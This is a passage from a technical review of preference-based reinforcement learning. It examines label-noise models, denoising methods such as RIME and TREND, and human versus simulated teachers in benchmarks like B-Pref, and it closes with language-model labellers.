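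Cheng and colleagues increased the query budget with the flip rate, which complicates these results. On Walker, every method received 500 queries at flip rates below 20% and 1,000 at 20% and above, and on Hammer the budget rose from 20,000 to 80,000. Comparisons between methods at one rate are fair, but a curve across rates understates the damage from label noise. With the Walker budget held at 500, RIME's return fell from 909 at a 10% flip rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the budget at 30% raised the return to 741. This is roughly what one would expect, since more labels are needed as noise increases, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off.

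The RIME paper also compared RIME with simpler remedies at a 30% flip rate. Label smoothing, which had barely helped in B-Pref's small test, did not help here (425 on Walker, against 431 for plain PEBBLE). Dropping up to 30% of the labels, starting with those with the largest losses, worked much better. It came close to RIME on Quadruped (295 against 301) and Button Press (74% against 80%), though not on Walker or Hammer. On some tasks, therefore, much of the gain comes from simply discarding suspicious labels rather than from RIME's particular threshold.

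RIME also did well with B-Pref's Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers, but Cheng and colleagues did not test Stoc, the omission that matters most for this method. If the model gives the two segments of a pair 55% and 45%, a wrong label has a divergence of only 0.8, far below the threshold, and stays in the training set. This does little harm if the true rewards are also close, but the error is serious if the pair is in fact easy and the model is merely undecided. In their one test with people, five students with no robotics background gave 100 labels for a backflip task and got nearly 40% of them wrong by the reference reward. RIME still learned the backflip and clearly beat PEBBLE.

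### Three reward models and a few demonstrations

A filter that relies on one reward model can also reinforce that model's mistakes. Once the model has learned a wrong label, that label has a low loss, so the filter keeps it. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models and uses each model's losses to select labels for another. In each batch, the second model trains on the 60% of labels with the lowest loss under the first. In the same way, the second model's losses are used to select labels for the third, and the third's for the first. The models start from different weights and train on the data in different orders, which makes it less likely that all three learn the same wrong label.

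TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The agent begins by imitating the expert instead of using PEBBLE's exploration phase. An imitation term stays in its loss afterwards, so part of the training signal is free of label noise.

The tests used uniform label flips at rates of 20%, 30% and 40% on three Meta-World tasks, with five runs each. At 40%, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. To control for the demonstrations, Huang and colleagues also gave them to PEBBLE and RIME, and both did worse than TREND. In an ablation on Button Press at 40% noise, plain PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model selection alone reached about 40% success, and adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%. A demonstration without the selection prevented total failure but didn't produce a strong agent. A result such as "90% success with 40% noise" therefore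 depends on demonstrations as well as labels, and it doesn't belong in a table beside methods that use only labels.

Huang and colleagues also checked how many of the selected labels were right. On Hammer, with 40% of all labels wrong, about 80% of the selected ones were right. Out of every 100 labels, the program keeps 60, of which about 48 are right and 12 wrong, so it discards about 28 wrong labels and 12 right ones. The share of selected labels that are right is more useful than a final success rate for judging a filter, and researchers can report it for any simulated benchmark.

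The 60% selection rate equals the share of correct labels at 40% noise. At 20% noise, 80 labels in 100 are correct but the program can keep at most 60, so it discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. Huang and colleagues recommend matching the rate to the estimated share of correct labels, but outside a simulation someone has to make that estimate.

### Errors that follow the features of the segments

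RIME's threshold and TREND's ranking both assume that wrong labels look odd to a model trained mostly on right ones. That is plausible for uniform flips, because the correct labels on similar pairs contradict them. If a teacher always errs on the same sort of pair, there may be few correct labels nearby to do this. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das test what happens then. They replace the constant ε with a function N(A, B), the probability of a flip given the two segments, and define several versions of it:

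- Similarity noise makes flips more likely for segments that resemble each other. One formula is N = min(1, 1/d²), where d is the distance between the two recordings. A variant measures distance after a neural network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), has compressed each segment into a short code.
- Magnitude noise targets pairs that differ a lot in the size of some chosen feature. On the walking and running tasks the feature is the torque at the joints, and on the robot-arm tasks it is the movement of the gripper.
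- Margin noise ranks pairs by the gap in reward that the current reward model predicts, and flips the labels with the smallest gaps until the desired share is wrong.
- Hybrid noise ranks pairs by a weighted mix of the model's uncertainty and either similarity or magnitude.
- Adversarial noise flips the labels whose wrong version has the smallest divergence from the model's prediction, which are the ones RIME's filter is most likely to accept.

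In the formula for magnitude noise, the probability of flipping a label depends on the order of the two segments, although the paper assumes that order makes no difference. The formula is N = σ(β · ln(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ)), where σ is the logistic function, β is 1 and Δ is the first segment's average magnitude minus the second's. When Δ is 3, the flip probability is 0.8, but swapping the segments changes it to 0.2. If pairs are in random order, the formula flips half of all labels on average. The experiments had noise rates of 10% to 40%, so they must have included some further step to set the rate.

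Li and colleagues ran RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped from DMControl, and on Sweep Into, Hammer and Button Press from Meta-World. They used flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, with five runs per condition, and kept each task's budget the same at every rate. On the DMControl tasks they had eight kinds of noise to compare with uniform flips, counting the variants. The table shows how many of the eight led to a lower average return than uniform flips at the same rate:

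| Task | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cheetah | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Quadruped | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Share of all 24 | 83% | 46% | 75% | 67% |

At a 10% noise rate, feature-dependent noise was harder than uniform noise in 83% of cases. The share falls below half at 20% and rises again at 30%, which would be strange if the noise rate were causing the change. All eight comparisons in a cell share the same five uniform-noise runs, so an unusually good or bad set of runs shifts all eight in the same direction. Five runs may also be too few to show whether the noise rate has a real effect. The differences between tasks are clearer. Feature-dependent noise was harder in 30 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 24 on Quadruped and 11 on Walker.

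On Meta-World, with five kinds of noise, the corresponding shares were 100%, 67%, 87% and 73%. (The paper's summary gives 53% at the 20% rate, but its own table of returns has 10 of 15 cases below uniform noise.)

Which feature the label errors depend on matters at least as much as whether they depend on one at all. On Cheetah at 40% noise, RIME's return was 309 with uniform flips, 2 with margin noise, and practically zero with a mix of similarity and margin noise. Magnitude noise, however, was often easier than uniform noise. On Button Press at 40% noise, RIME's return was 2,907 with magnitude noise and 1,238 with uniform flips. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise magnitude errors because they all occur on pairs with an obvious common feature.

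Similarity noise was also mild on Walker, with a return of 360 at the 40% rate against 120 for uniform flips. Similar clips usually have similar rewards, so mislabelling them does little harm. On Hammer, similarity noise was more harmful than uniform flips, with a return of 1,378 against 4,058 at the 10% rate. In a manipulation task, a few centimetres may separate a hit from a miss, so two clips that look nearly identical can have very different rewards.

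The adversarial noise, designed with RIME's filter in mind, was usually harder than uniform flips on the other tasks. On Walker it was easier at every rate, which suggests that an error that gets past a filter isn't necessarily harmful.

### Does denoising still pay?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE and two methods that build on it, SURF and RUNE, none of which has a mechanism for finding wrong labels. SURF creates extra training labels from the reward model's confident predictions, and RUNE rewards the agent for exploring where several reward models disagree. Li and colleagues report that in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best of the four methods. They conclude that an explicit denoising method may fail to generalise.

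These percentages are less bad for RIME than they sound. If four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75% of the time, so 63% and 56% are better than average. The tables of final returns are more favorable to RIME. Judged by highest average return, it came first in 6 of 32 cases on Cheetah, 16 on Walker and 23 on Quadruped, so it missed first place 81%, 50% and 28% of the time. The published figures presumably use a stricter definition of "consistently". RIME had a higher average than PEBBLE in 13, 21 and 28 of the 32 cases on the same three tasks.

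RIME looks bad only on Cheetah, and feature-dependent noise cannot fully explain this, because RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE on Cheetah in its own paper, which used only uniform flips. Still, RIME's large collapses on Cheetah, such as the one under margin noise at 40%, are evidence that its filter can fail badly. SURF often did worst, probably because a reward model trained on wrong labels passes its errors on to the labels it creates.

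The ranking of the noise types also differs between methods. On Button Press at the 10% rate, all seven feature-dependent types tested with PEBBLE led to higher returns than uniform flips did, while all five tested with RIME led to lower returns. Feature-dependent noise is therefore "hard" partly because RIME handles uniform flips well, which leaves more room for returns to fall.

### When methods do not face the same errors

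Margin noise is a flawed test for comparing methods because it flips the labels on which the learner's own reward model is least certain, so each method gets different errors. For example, if segment A has a true total reward of 40 and segment B has 10, a reward model that is still inaccurate might predict a gap of only 0.1. The teacher's label then flips and trains the model to prefer the much worse segment. Another method's model might predict a gap of 6 and get the correct label. As a reward model improves, its smallest predicted gaps fall increasingly on pairs that really are close, so the errors do less damage. Two methods can therefore both have 20% of their labels wrong while the weaker one gets the more damaging errors.

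All the hybrids and adversarial noise have this problem too. Of the eight types, only the two similarity versions and plain magnitude noise depend on the segments alone. Margin noise is still useful as a stress test of one method, but a comparison of methods should define closeness by the true reward, or by a reward model trained beforehand and frozen. Li and colleagues did something similar for the compressed-distance version, whose encoder they trained on data from an earlier run.

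Li and colleagues tried several weights for the mix of magnitude and margin noise and list an "optimum" for each task and flip rate, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. If the optimum is the weight that did the most damage, some of the mix's extra difficulty over uniform flips also comes from picking the worst of several results. The similarity hybrids don't raise this concern because they used a weight of 0.5 throughout.

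Knowing the pattern of the errors helps a great deal. On Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues gave less weight to labels on similar pairs, or ignored them, and this improved on RIME when they also knew the noise rate. They concede that having this knowledge is a strict assumption. Outside robotics, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also treats learning from errors that depend on the comparison as an open problem.

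### Simulated teams of annotators

Real projects often spread the labelling over many people. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 100 annotators per task, each with its own random draw of B-Pref's settings. The rationality constant was 1, 5 or infinite, the discount factor was between 0.8 and 1, and the flip rate and equality threshold were each between 0 and 0.2. For each query, the program picked an annotator at random. At a discount factor of 0.8, the last ten steps of a segment carry 89% of the weight, so some annotators mostly ignored the earlier steps. Ties were rare because the threshold was at most 0.2, while a segment's total reward could reach 50.

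PEBBLE's return on Walker fell from about 1,000 with an error-free teacher to roughly half that with the team, and on Quadruped it failed to learn a workable policy. Xue and colleagues limit how far any label can change the reward model. Their network maps each state and action to a probability distribution over a small set of hidden variables, and a penalty pulls that distribution towards a standard normal. They gave the penalty an unusually high weight of 100. On Cheetah, the return was around 200 with a weight of 1, 400 with a weight of 10 and nearly 600 with a weight of 100. The method combines the outputs of several reward models, giving each model more weight where its hidden distribution is further from the standard normal, which Xue and colleagues take as a sign of confidence. With this method added, PEBBLE nearly matched its error-free results on most of the six tasks, in averages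 over five runs. According to Cheng and colleagues, though, the method needed about 100 times as many labels as RIME's experiments used.

These annotators all judge by the same true reward and differ only in the errors they make, so their preferences aren't diverse, despite the title. The labels also don't identify who gave them, so the learner can't distinguish a randomly chosen annotator from a single teacher whose settings change from one query to the next. The experiment is a good test of mixed errors, but a benchmark that tests disagreement itself would have to give several annotators the same pair or reveal who answered.

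Xue and colleagues also varied the number of annotators on Cheetah and found that their method's advantage over PEBBLE grew as the team went from one to ten to a hundred. They attribute this to diversity among the annotators. But a single annotator's randomly drawn flip rate may be nearly 0 or nearly 0.2, whereas the average across a team of 100 will always be close to 0.1. Separating the effect of diversity from this chance variation would require repeating the one-annotator experiment with several different annotators.

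### Why a less rational teacher can be more informative

A teacher that makes more errors does not always provide less information. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that chooses which teacher to ask, where the teachers differ only in their rationality constant β. A perfectly rational teacher, like Oracle, shows only which option is better, not by how much. A teacher with β = 1 picks the better option 52% of the time when the options differ in reward by 0.1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2, so after enough answers the learner can estimate the difference from the error rate.

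In a simulated restaurant-recommendation task, the learner could ask 100 questions and choose among 21 teachers with values of β from 0 to 4. It did better when it chose the teacher whose answer would most improve its estimate than when it always asked the most rational one. The best β was high at first, when the learner still had to find out which option was better, and fell as the remaining uncertainty shifted to how much better it was.

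The result holds only if the error rate depends on the size of the gap. Uniform flips added to error-free answers occur at the same rate for every gap, so they carry no information about its size and only make learning harder. PEBBLE may not gain anything from a less rational teacher either, because it has to fit a whole network without being given any teacher's β, whereas the learner of Barnett and colleagues is given each β and estimates only three reward weights. Still, a simulated teacher with a higher error rate isn't necessarily harder to learn from.

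### Which noise conditions a robustness claim needs

Showing that a method is robust to label noise requires a baseline run with error-free labels. With the error-free Oracle teacher, RIME scored 959 on Walker and PEBBLE scored 877, so part of RIME's lead under noise may be unrelated to how it handles noise. A more useful comparison is the share of its own error-free score that each method keeps under noise.

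A benchmark should then test uniform flips at several rates, with the query budget held constant. The usual 10% rate is too low to separate methods on easy tasks. On Button Press, PEBBLE still succeeded 93% of the time with 10% of labels flipped, but only 22% of the time with 30% flipped. A 40% condition would also be useful because the students in the RIME experiment had an error rate close to that.

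Besides uniform noise, a benchmark should include at least two conditions with the same share of wrong labels. In one, the errors fall mainly on pairs with close true rewards. In the other, they depend on a feature of the segments, under a rule fixed before training and independent of any method's reward model. Similarity is a sensible feature to use because its effect differed so much between Walker and Hammer. Papers that make claims about crowdsourced labels should also test with a team of teachers and publish each member's settings.

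For every condition, researchers should report the share of labels that were wrong and the average gap in true reward between the two segments on those labels. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in two experiments on Walker, where a segment can earn at most 50. If the average gap on the wrong labels is 1 in the first experiment and 15 in the second, the second is a far harder test, but readers couldn't tell that from the share of wrong labels alone.

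## Human teachers against simulated ones

Researchers build errors into simulated teachers so that their results will carry over to people. Several studies have tested whether the results do carry over by training the same methods with both human and simulated teachers. Their findings conflict on how much the type of teacher matters, and even on which type leads to better agents.

### What simulation offers

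Lee and colleagues regard real human input as the ideal and simulation as a practical substitute. Simulation is fast and provides a true reward for scoring. It is also repeatable, because every method can be tested with a teacher that behaves in exactly the same way, whereas a person who labels clips for a second method has already had practice on the first.

These advantages matter most in online training, where each run produces its own behaviour and needs its own labels. Comparing two methods on four tasks, with ten runs per method on each task, takes 80 runs. At 1,000 queries per run, people would have to answer 80,000 queries, and a third method would add 40,000 more.

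In offline preference-based RL, the pairs can come from a fixed dataset, so people can label them once and later papers can reuse the labels. Simulated teachers therefore save much less work, except for methods that choose their own queries.

### The first comparisons

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human and simulated teachers. On eight simulated robot tasks, they compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an error-free program. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 human labels often performed about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated ones.

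Human teachers did better than simulated ones in two cases. The instructions for Ant, a four-legged robot, asked labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns any reward. The labellers favoured any progress towards passing, which gave the agent a learning signal much earlier.

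Giving partial credit in this way is called reward shaping, and it can also make results worse. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider, probably because of shaping. They did clearly worse in Breakout and Pong, where the labellers' attempts at shaping produced reward models that didn't match the game's score. None of SimTeacher's five settings simulates shaping, so B-Pref cannot measure its benefits or its harm.

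The 2017 results are weak evidence for any single task because each human curve comes from one run. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels did worse on most Atari games: labelling errors, disagreement between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels on a narrow range of behaviour. Their experiment couldn't separate these causes.

### Preference Transformer

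*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) made a much more detailed comparison. The standard reward model scores each step from the current state and action alone and adds up the scores. Preference Transformer's reward model also uses everything earlier in the segment to score each step, and learns how much weight each step should have in the total.

They compared it with the standard model and with an LSTM, a network that remembers earlier steps but gives every step equal weight. All three learned offline with the same algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), on 12 datasets, with eight runs each. Four datasets show an ant-like robot finding its way through a maze, four show a one-legged Hopper or a two-legged Walker moving forward, and four show a robot arm lifting a cube or moving a can.

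The human labels came from the researchers themselves, because they expected crowdworkers' labels to be noisy. They labelled 100 pairs for each medium-sized maze dataset and 1,000 for each large one, and 100 or 500 for each of the others. Each clip lasted three seconds, or 100 steps. The simulated teacher was error-free. The table shows the average scores, where 100 is expert performance in the first two groups and the arm scores are success rates:

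| Tasks | Teacher | Standard model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Simulated | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker | Simulated | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Hopper and Walker | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Simulated | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Both baselines did worse with human labels than with simulated ones in every group, while Preference Transformer's averages changed by less than four points. On Hopper and Walker, the LSTM came first with simulated labels, and Preference Transformer was only half a point ahead of the standard model. With human labels, Preference Transformer came first, 21 points ahead of the standard model.

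A few unstable results account for much of this. On the two Walker datasets, both baselines scored slightly higher on average with human labels than with simulated ones, so all of their loss in that group came from the Hopper datasets. On one Hopper dataset, the standard model scored 63 with simulated labels and 12 with human ones, with a standard deviation of 30 across the eight human-label runs. On the other, Preference Transformer scored only 39 with simulated labels, compared with 69 with human ones.

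Kim and colleagues also compared the labels directly and found "quite high" disagreement between human and simulated teachers on all tasks. They conclude that tests with simulated teachers can be misleading, and that existing benchmarks built on them may not be enough. Two of the researchers, Kimin Lee and Pieter Abbeel, had also co-written B-Pref.

However, labellers can disagree with the true reward without making a mistake. Under the maze instructions, they had to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal. For Walker, they had to mark down abnormal gaits, such as walking on one leg, even if the robot had gone further. Walker's reward combines forward speed, a bonus for not falling and a penalty for effort, so the people and the simulated teacher applied different standards. A simulated teacher could also follow the written instructions,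 by checking first for a fall and then for distance. Comparing human labels with that teacher's answers would separate people's mistakes from the difference in standards.

The instructions also direct attention to context, which Preference Transformer was designed to capture. The same researchers designed the method and gave the labels. All three reward models trained on the same labels, so this didn't directly favour one of them, but labels from people with no stake in the method would be a stronger test.

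### Later comparisons

A second study found the opposite effect. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained policies from preferences without a reward model. As baselines, they paired Preference Transformer's reward model with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL (conservative Q-learning). Their own method and the IQL version did about as well with simulated labels as with human ones, but the CQL version did much worse. The effect of the teacher can therefore depend on the algorithm that trains the agent, even with the same reward model. The ranking of the three methods didn't change, because the CQL version already had the lowest average with human labels.

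This study also provides a check on repeatability. An and colleagues reused the public human labels for Hopper and Walker. On the two datasets recorded from partly trained agents, the IQL version of Preference Transformer scored 60 and 43 in their five runs, compared with 85 and 71 in the original paper. The method and labels were nominally the same, yet the scores differ by 25 and 28 points, more than any change between teachers in the table above.

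*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller overall difference. Its method starts from only ten labelled pairs, then labels thousands more by using a pretrained video network to measure how closely new clips resemble the labelled ones. Across seven datasets with five runs each, the method averaged 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones.

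Most of that gap comes from one dataset, a mix of expert and mediocre Walker recordings, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Without it, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9. The Preference Transformer team labeled the Walker data. Four people from outside robotics labeled the four robot-arm tasks, where no score changed by more than two points. Expertise in robotics therefore doesn't guarantee that human labels will match the simulation's results.

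The comparison lists the same simulated result for Plate Slide and Sweep Into, a score of 57.6 with a standard deviation of 5.4. The main results give Sweep Into the same score but a standard deviation of 7.4, so the error is probably only in the standard deviation and doesn't affect the average of 78.6.

The omission of an eighth dataset from the comparison between teachers matters more. This dataset contains Hopper recordings from a partly trained agent. Every baseline failed on it with simulated labels, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels, and their method scored 91.1. If the method would have scored below 68.8 with simulated labels, including the dataset would have given human labels the higher average. But on the same dataset, Kim and colleagues had reported reasonable results with simulated labels and a collapse of the standard model with human ones. Because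 the two papers' results conflict, we can't tell from this dataset which teacher is better.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) is a platform and benchmark suite that uses crowdsourced labels. Luu and colleagues cite it as an example of reward learning that can take thousands of human queries. Larger collections of human labels like this one make it possible to repeat the Preference Transformer comparison with labellers who did not help design the methods.

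### What people see in a clip

Kim and colleagues give an example with two clips of the ant in the maze. The simulated teacher prefers the clip in which the ant is closer to the goal but lying on its back. The human prefers the one in which the ant is still on its feet, taking into account that an ant on its back is unlikely to get any further after the clip ends.

The maze's standard reward is zero until the ant comes within a fixed distance of the goal, so two clips recorded far from the goal would tie. The simulated teacher in the example must therefore have used some measure of distance as well. On tasks with such sparse rewards, the reported disagreement between human and simulated teachers depends heavily on how researchers break or count these ties.

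People also give some moments more weight than others. In the maze, Preference Transformer's learned weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. SimTeacher can give more weight to the end of a segment, but not to a particular event wherever it occurs in the segment.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, offer a more precise account of what people might be judging. In their model, a teacher prefers the segment with the lower regret, meaning the one that falls less far short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the highest return that an agent could expect from state s onward. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting,

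regret = V*(first state) − (sum of rewards + V*(last state))

and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

The standard formula has the same form but uses only the sum of rewards. Regret also counts the agent's starting and ending positions.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches an exit, and 1 extra point for crossing an unavoidable puddle. It starts six steps from the exit, so V* is −7. In segment A it takes two steps towards the exit and crosses the puddle. In segment B it takes two steps away from the exit.

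| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | −3 | −2 |
| V* of first state | −7 | −7 |
| V* of last state | −4 | −9 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The standard formula gives a probability of 0.73 that B is preferred, because B stays out of the puddle. The regret model gives a probability of 0.98 that A is preferred. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher sum of rewards, but the scraped car has the lower regret.

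The two models agree when actions have predictable results and both segments start in the same state and end when the task ends. Segments cut from the middle of an episode don't meet these conditions. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their segments generally began from different states, which makes human comparisons harder to interpret.

The full regret model replaces the actual outcome of each action with its expected outcome when outcomes depend partly on luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket can then have high regret, because it was a poor decision. The model assumes that people prefer a good decision to a lucky result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either, and that training or the labelling interface can influence which they use. The model also assumes that labellers can recognise a good decision, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the task.

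Knox and colleagues tested the model on human preferences collected in a grid world, where an agent moves between squares. Regret predicted the preferences better than summed reward did, and reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. A grid world is much easier to judge than a robot with many joints, so the result doesn't show how well labellers can assess regret in B-Pref's tasks.

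*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens if people judge segments by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. A step's advantage is the value of its action minus the value of the best action, and a segment's regret is the sum of its steps' advantages with the sign reversed. Fitting the standard formula to these judgements therefore produces advantages, which the learner treats as rewards. In the corridor example, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so an agent that maximises advantages still heads for the exit.

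Shifting the advantages so that they average zero can reward an agent for never reaching the exit. Suppose a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, a step away has −2, and three in four steps in the data lead away. The average is then −1.5, so the shift adds 1.5 to every step. A step towards the exit now gives a reward of 1.5 and a step away gives −0.5, so the agent can gain 1 point for every two steps by pacing back and forth forever. The added constant does no harm when episodes have a fixed length, as in B-Pref, so a B-Pref score would not reveal the problem even if its teachers judged by regret.

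A benchmark could include a simulated teacher that compares segments by regret. B-Pref already trains a SAC agent on the true reward to normalise its scores, and SAC learns to estimate the return that follows each action. The benchmark could use that estimate in place of V* to compute an approximate regret for any segment. The teacher would be only as good as the estimate, but it would prefer an ant still on its feet to a fallen one whenever the estimate reflected the fallen ant's poor chance of reaching the goal.

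### Is the test circular?

B-Pref's Stoc teacher draws its answers from a Bradley-Terry model of summed rewards, and PEBBLE and PrefPPO fit the same kind of model to those answers. The learner therefore starts with the correct model of its teacher and only has to estimate the rewards. The Oracle teacher is the same model with the randomness removed. Human answers may not follow this model, and a good score with Stoc is no evidence that a method works when they don't.

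Simulated labels favour some methods over others. If one method fits summed rewards and another can also learn that people react strongly to a fall, the second method's extra flexibility has nothing to capture in simulated labels and may slow its learning. The Hopper and Walker results fit this pattern, since Preference Transformer's lead over the standard model was negligible with simulated labels and large with human ones. But its lead in the maze was large with both (24 and 29 points), so a richer reward model can also help when the teacher follows the simple formula. Kim and colleagues suggest that using the history gives the agent a better-shaped reward.

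The objection applies less to B-Pref's other teachers. No set of rewards can explain the Mistake teacher's error rates, and the Myopic teacher weights the steps unequally while the learner weights them equally. Lee and colleagues also hid the type and degree of each teacher's flaws from the learner. But all six teachers start from the same true reward and ignore everything outside the clip, so none of them tests the differences that Kim and Knox describe.

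Simulated teachers let experimenters control labelling errors and so isolate their effects, which human labels do not allow. Christiano and colleagues had three possible explanations for their weaker Atari results but could not choose between them. A simulation can test each one separately, by flipping a tenth of the labels, mixing several annotators or making the pace of labelling uneven. If only the uneven pace hurts the agent, a steadier schedule is worth trying with people. Human data are still needed to establish how often people make each error and whether they are trying to judge the true reward at all.

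Experiments with simulated teachers can support claims about causes, such as "this filter removes random flips", but they don't support the claim that a method will learn better from people. That depends on the mix of errors people make and standards they apply.

### How accurate a simulated teacher has to be

No simulation will match people exactly, so it is important to know how much its errors matter. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the closely related problem of how accurate a learner's model of human behaviour must be for the learner to infer the right reward. Learning rewards from people would be hopeless if a small error in the model could cause a catastrophic error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan identify assumptions they consider reasonable under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion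 to the error in the model. They also test their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

This is encouraging because a better model of people reliably tightens the bound on the error in the inferred reward. However, the bound doesn't establish how accurate that model must be for a benchmark to rank methods correctly, since even a small error in the reward can change which of two similar methods scores higher.

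How closely scores from simulated teachers must match those from human teachers depends on how far apart the compared methods are. If replacing the simulated teacher with people changes each method's score by at most 5 points, two methods more than 10 points apart will keep their order, but methods 3 points apart may swap. In the Preference Transformer experiments, the group averages changed by up to 17 points, so this rule would guarantee the order only for gaps above 34 points. No two methods were that far apart. The rule assumes the worst case, in which one score rises while the other falls. If all methods lose about the same amount, even a large change leaves the order intact.

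### Rank agreement

Researchers can test directly whether simulation is good enough for choosing between methods. They rank several methods with simulated labels, rank the same methods with human labels, and measure how closely the two orders match. This is rank agreement. One common measure, Kendall's tau, takes every pair of methods and computes

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

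The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Kim and colleagues published enough scores to work this out for their study. With three methods there are three pairs per dataset, or 36 across the 12 datasets:

| Tasks | Same order | Opposite order | Tied | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hopper and Walker | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0.17 |
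| Robot arm | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 11 | 1 | 0.36 |

Simulated labels predicted the ranking of methods under human labels almost perfectly in the maze, but no better than chance on the robot arm. The arm result is weaker evidence against simulated labels than it appears, because several methods had nearly equal scores there. On one dataset, all three methods scored within 1.5 points of each other with simulated labels, so chance could easily have decided their order.

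Low agreement between the method rankings obtained with human and simulated teachers is evidence against simulation only if rankings from repeated experiments with the same teacher agree better. Researchers can check this by splitting each method's runs into two halves and ranking the methods separately in each. If the two halves agree with a tau of only 0.4, a tau of 0.36 between teachers is about as high as anyone could expect.

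The other comparisons provide even less evidence. An and colleagues' three methods kept the same order on average, but two unrelated rankings of three methods would match one time in six. Luu and colleagues compared the two teachers only on their own method, which gives no ranking. For language models, the AlpacaFarm paper, which presents a simulator of human feedback, did check how well rankings carry over to people.

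A convincing test in robotics would need to compare more methods. Six methods give 15 pairs of methods and 720 possible rankings, so a close match between the human and simulated rankings would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The simulated teacher and at least two separate groups of people should label the same queries, which is easiest offline. If the two groups' rankings agree with a tau of 0.7, and the simulated teacher's ranking agrees with each of them about as well, then the simulated teacher is as good a guide for choosing between those methods as a second group of people.

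## Language models as teachers

A language model can answer queries from a written description of the task, so it suits researchers who can't afford human labels and have no true reward function from which to build a simulated teacher. But the language model's answers depend on the prompt and the model version, and researchers can't set its error rate as they can in SimTeacher.

### From two images to a label

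*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, as the teacher for PEBBLE. Each segment is a single image, and the program draws pairs at random from the images it stored during training.

Labelling a pair takes two steps. The model first receives both images and a short goal, such as "to open the drawer", and describes each image and any differences relevant to the goal. The program then sends back the description without the images and asks for 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, or −1 if the description is uncertain or gives no difference. The training set excludes pairs labelled −1, so the model in effect skips pairs that look alike. Asking for the label in a single step lowered performance on three of four tasks.

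Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks, with five runs each: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), three Meta-World tasks, and three tasks with cloth, rope or water. They used Google's Gemini-Pro as the teacher on every task except Fold Cloth, where it did poorly and they used OpenAI's GPT-4V instead. On the other six tasks, agents trained on the model's labels did at least as well as agents trained on labels from the true reward. The labels were right more often than wrong on all seven tasks, and were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress.

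On the Meta-World tasks, the team made the teacher's job easier by making the robot arm invisible in the images, moving the camera so that the object was near the centre, and starting the gripper close to the object. Experiments that omit these steps are a harder test, even though the task names are the same.

A single image also can't show speed or direction. A still of Walker in mid-stride looks much the same whether the robot is about to take another step or fall over. None of the seven tasks involves walking, so the results don't show that the method would work on the half of B-Pref's tasks that do.

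### Models that write a scoring program

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model a description of the task and an outline of the environment as Python classes. The model then writes a function that scores a whole segment from its states and actions. This function answers every query without the model seeing any of them, and its scores can reflect things that a still image hides, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

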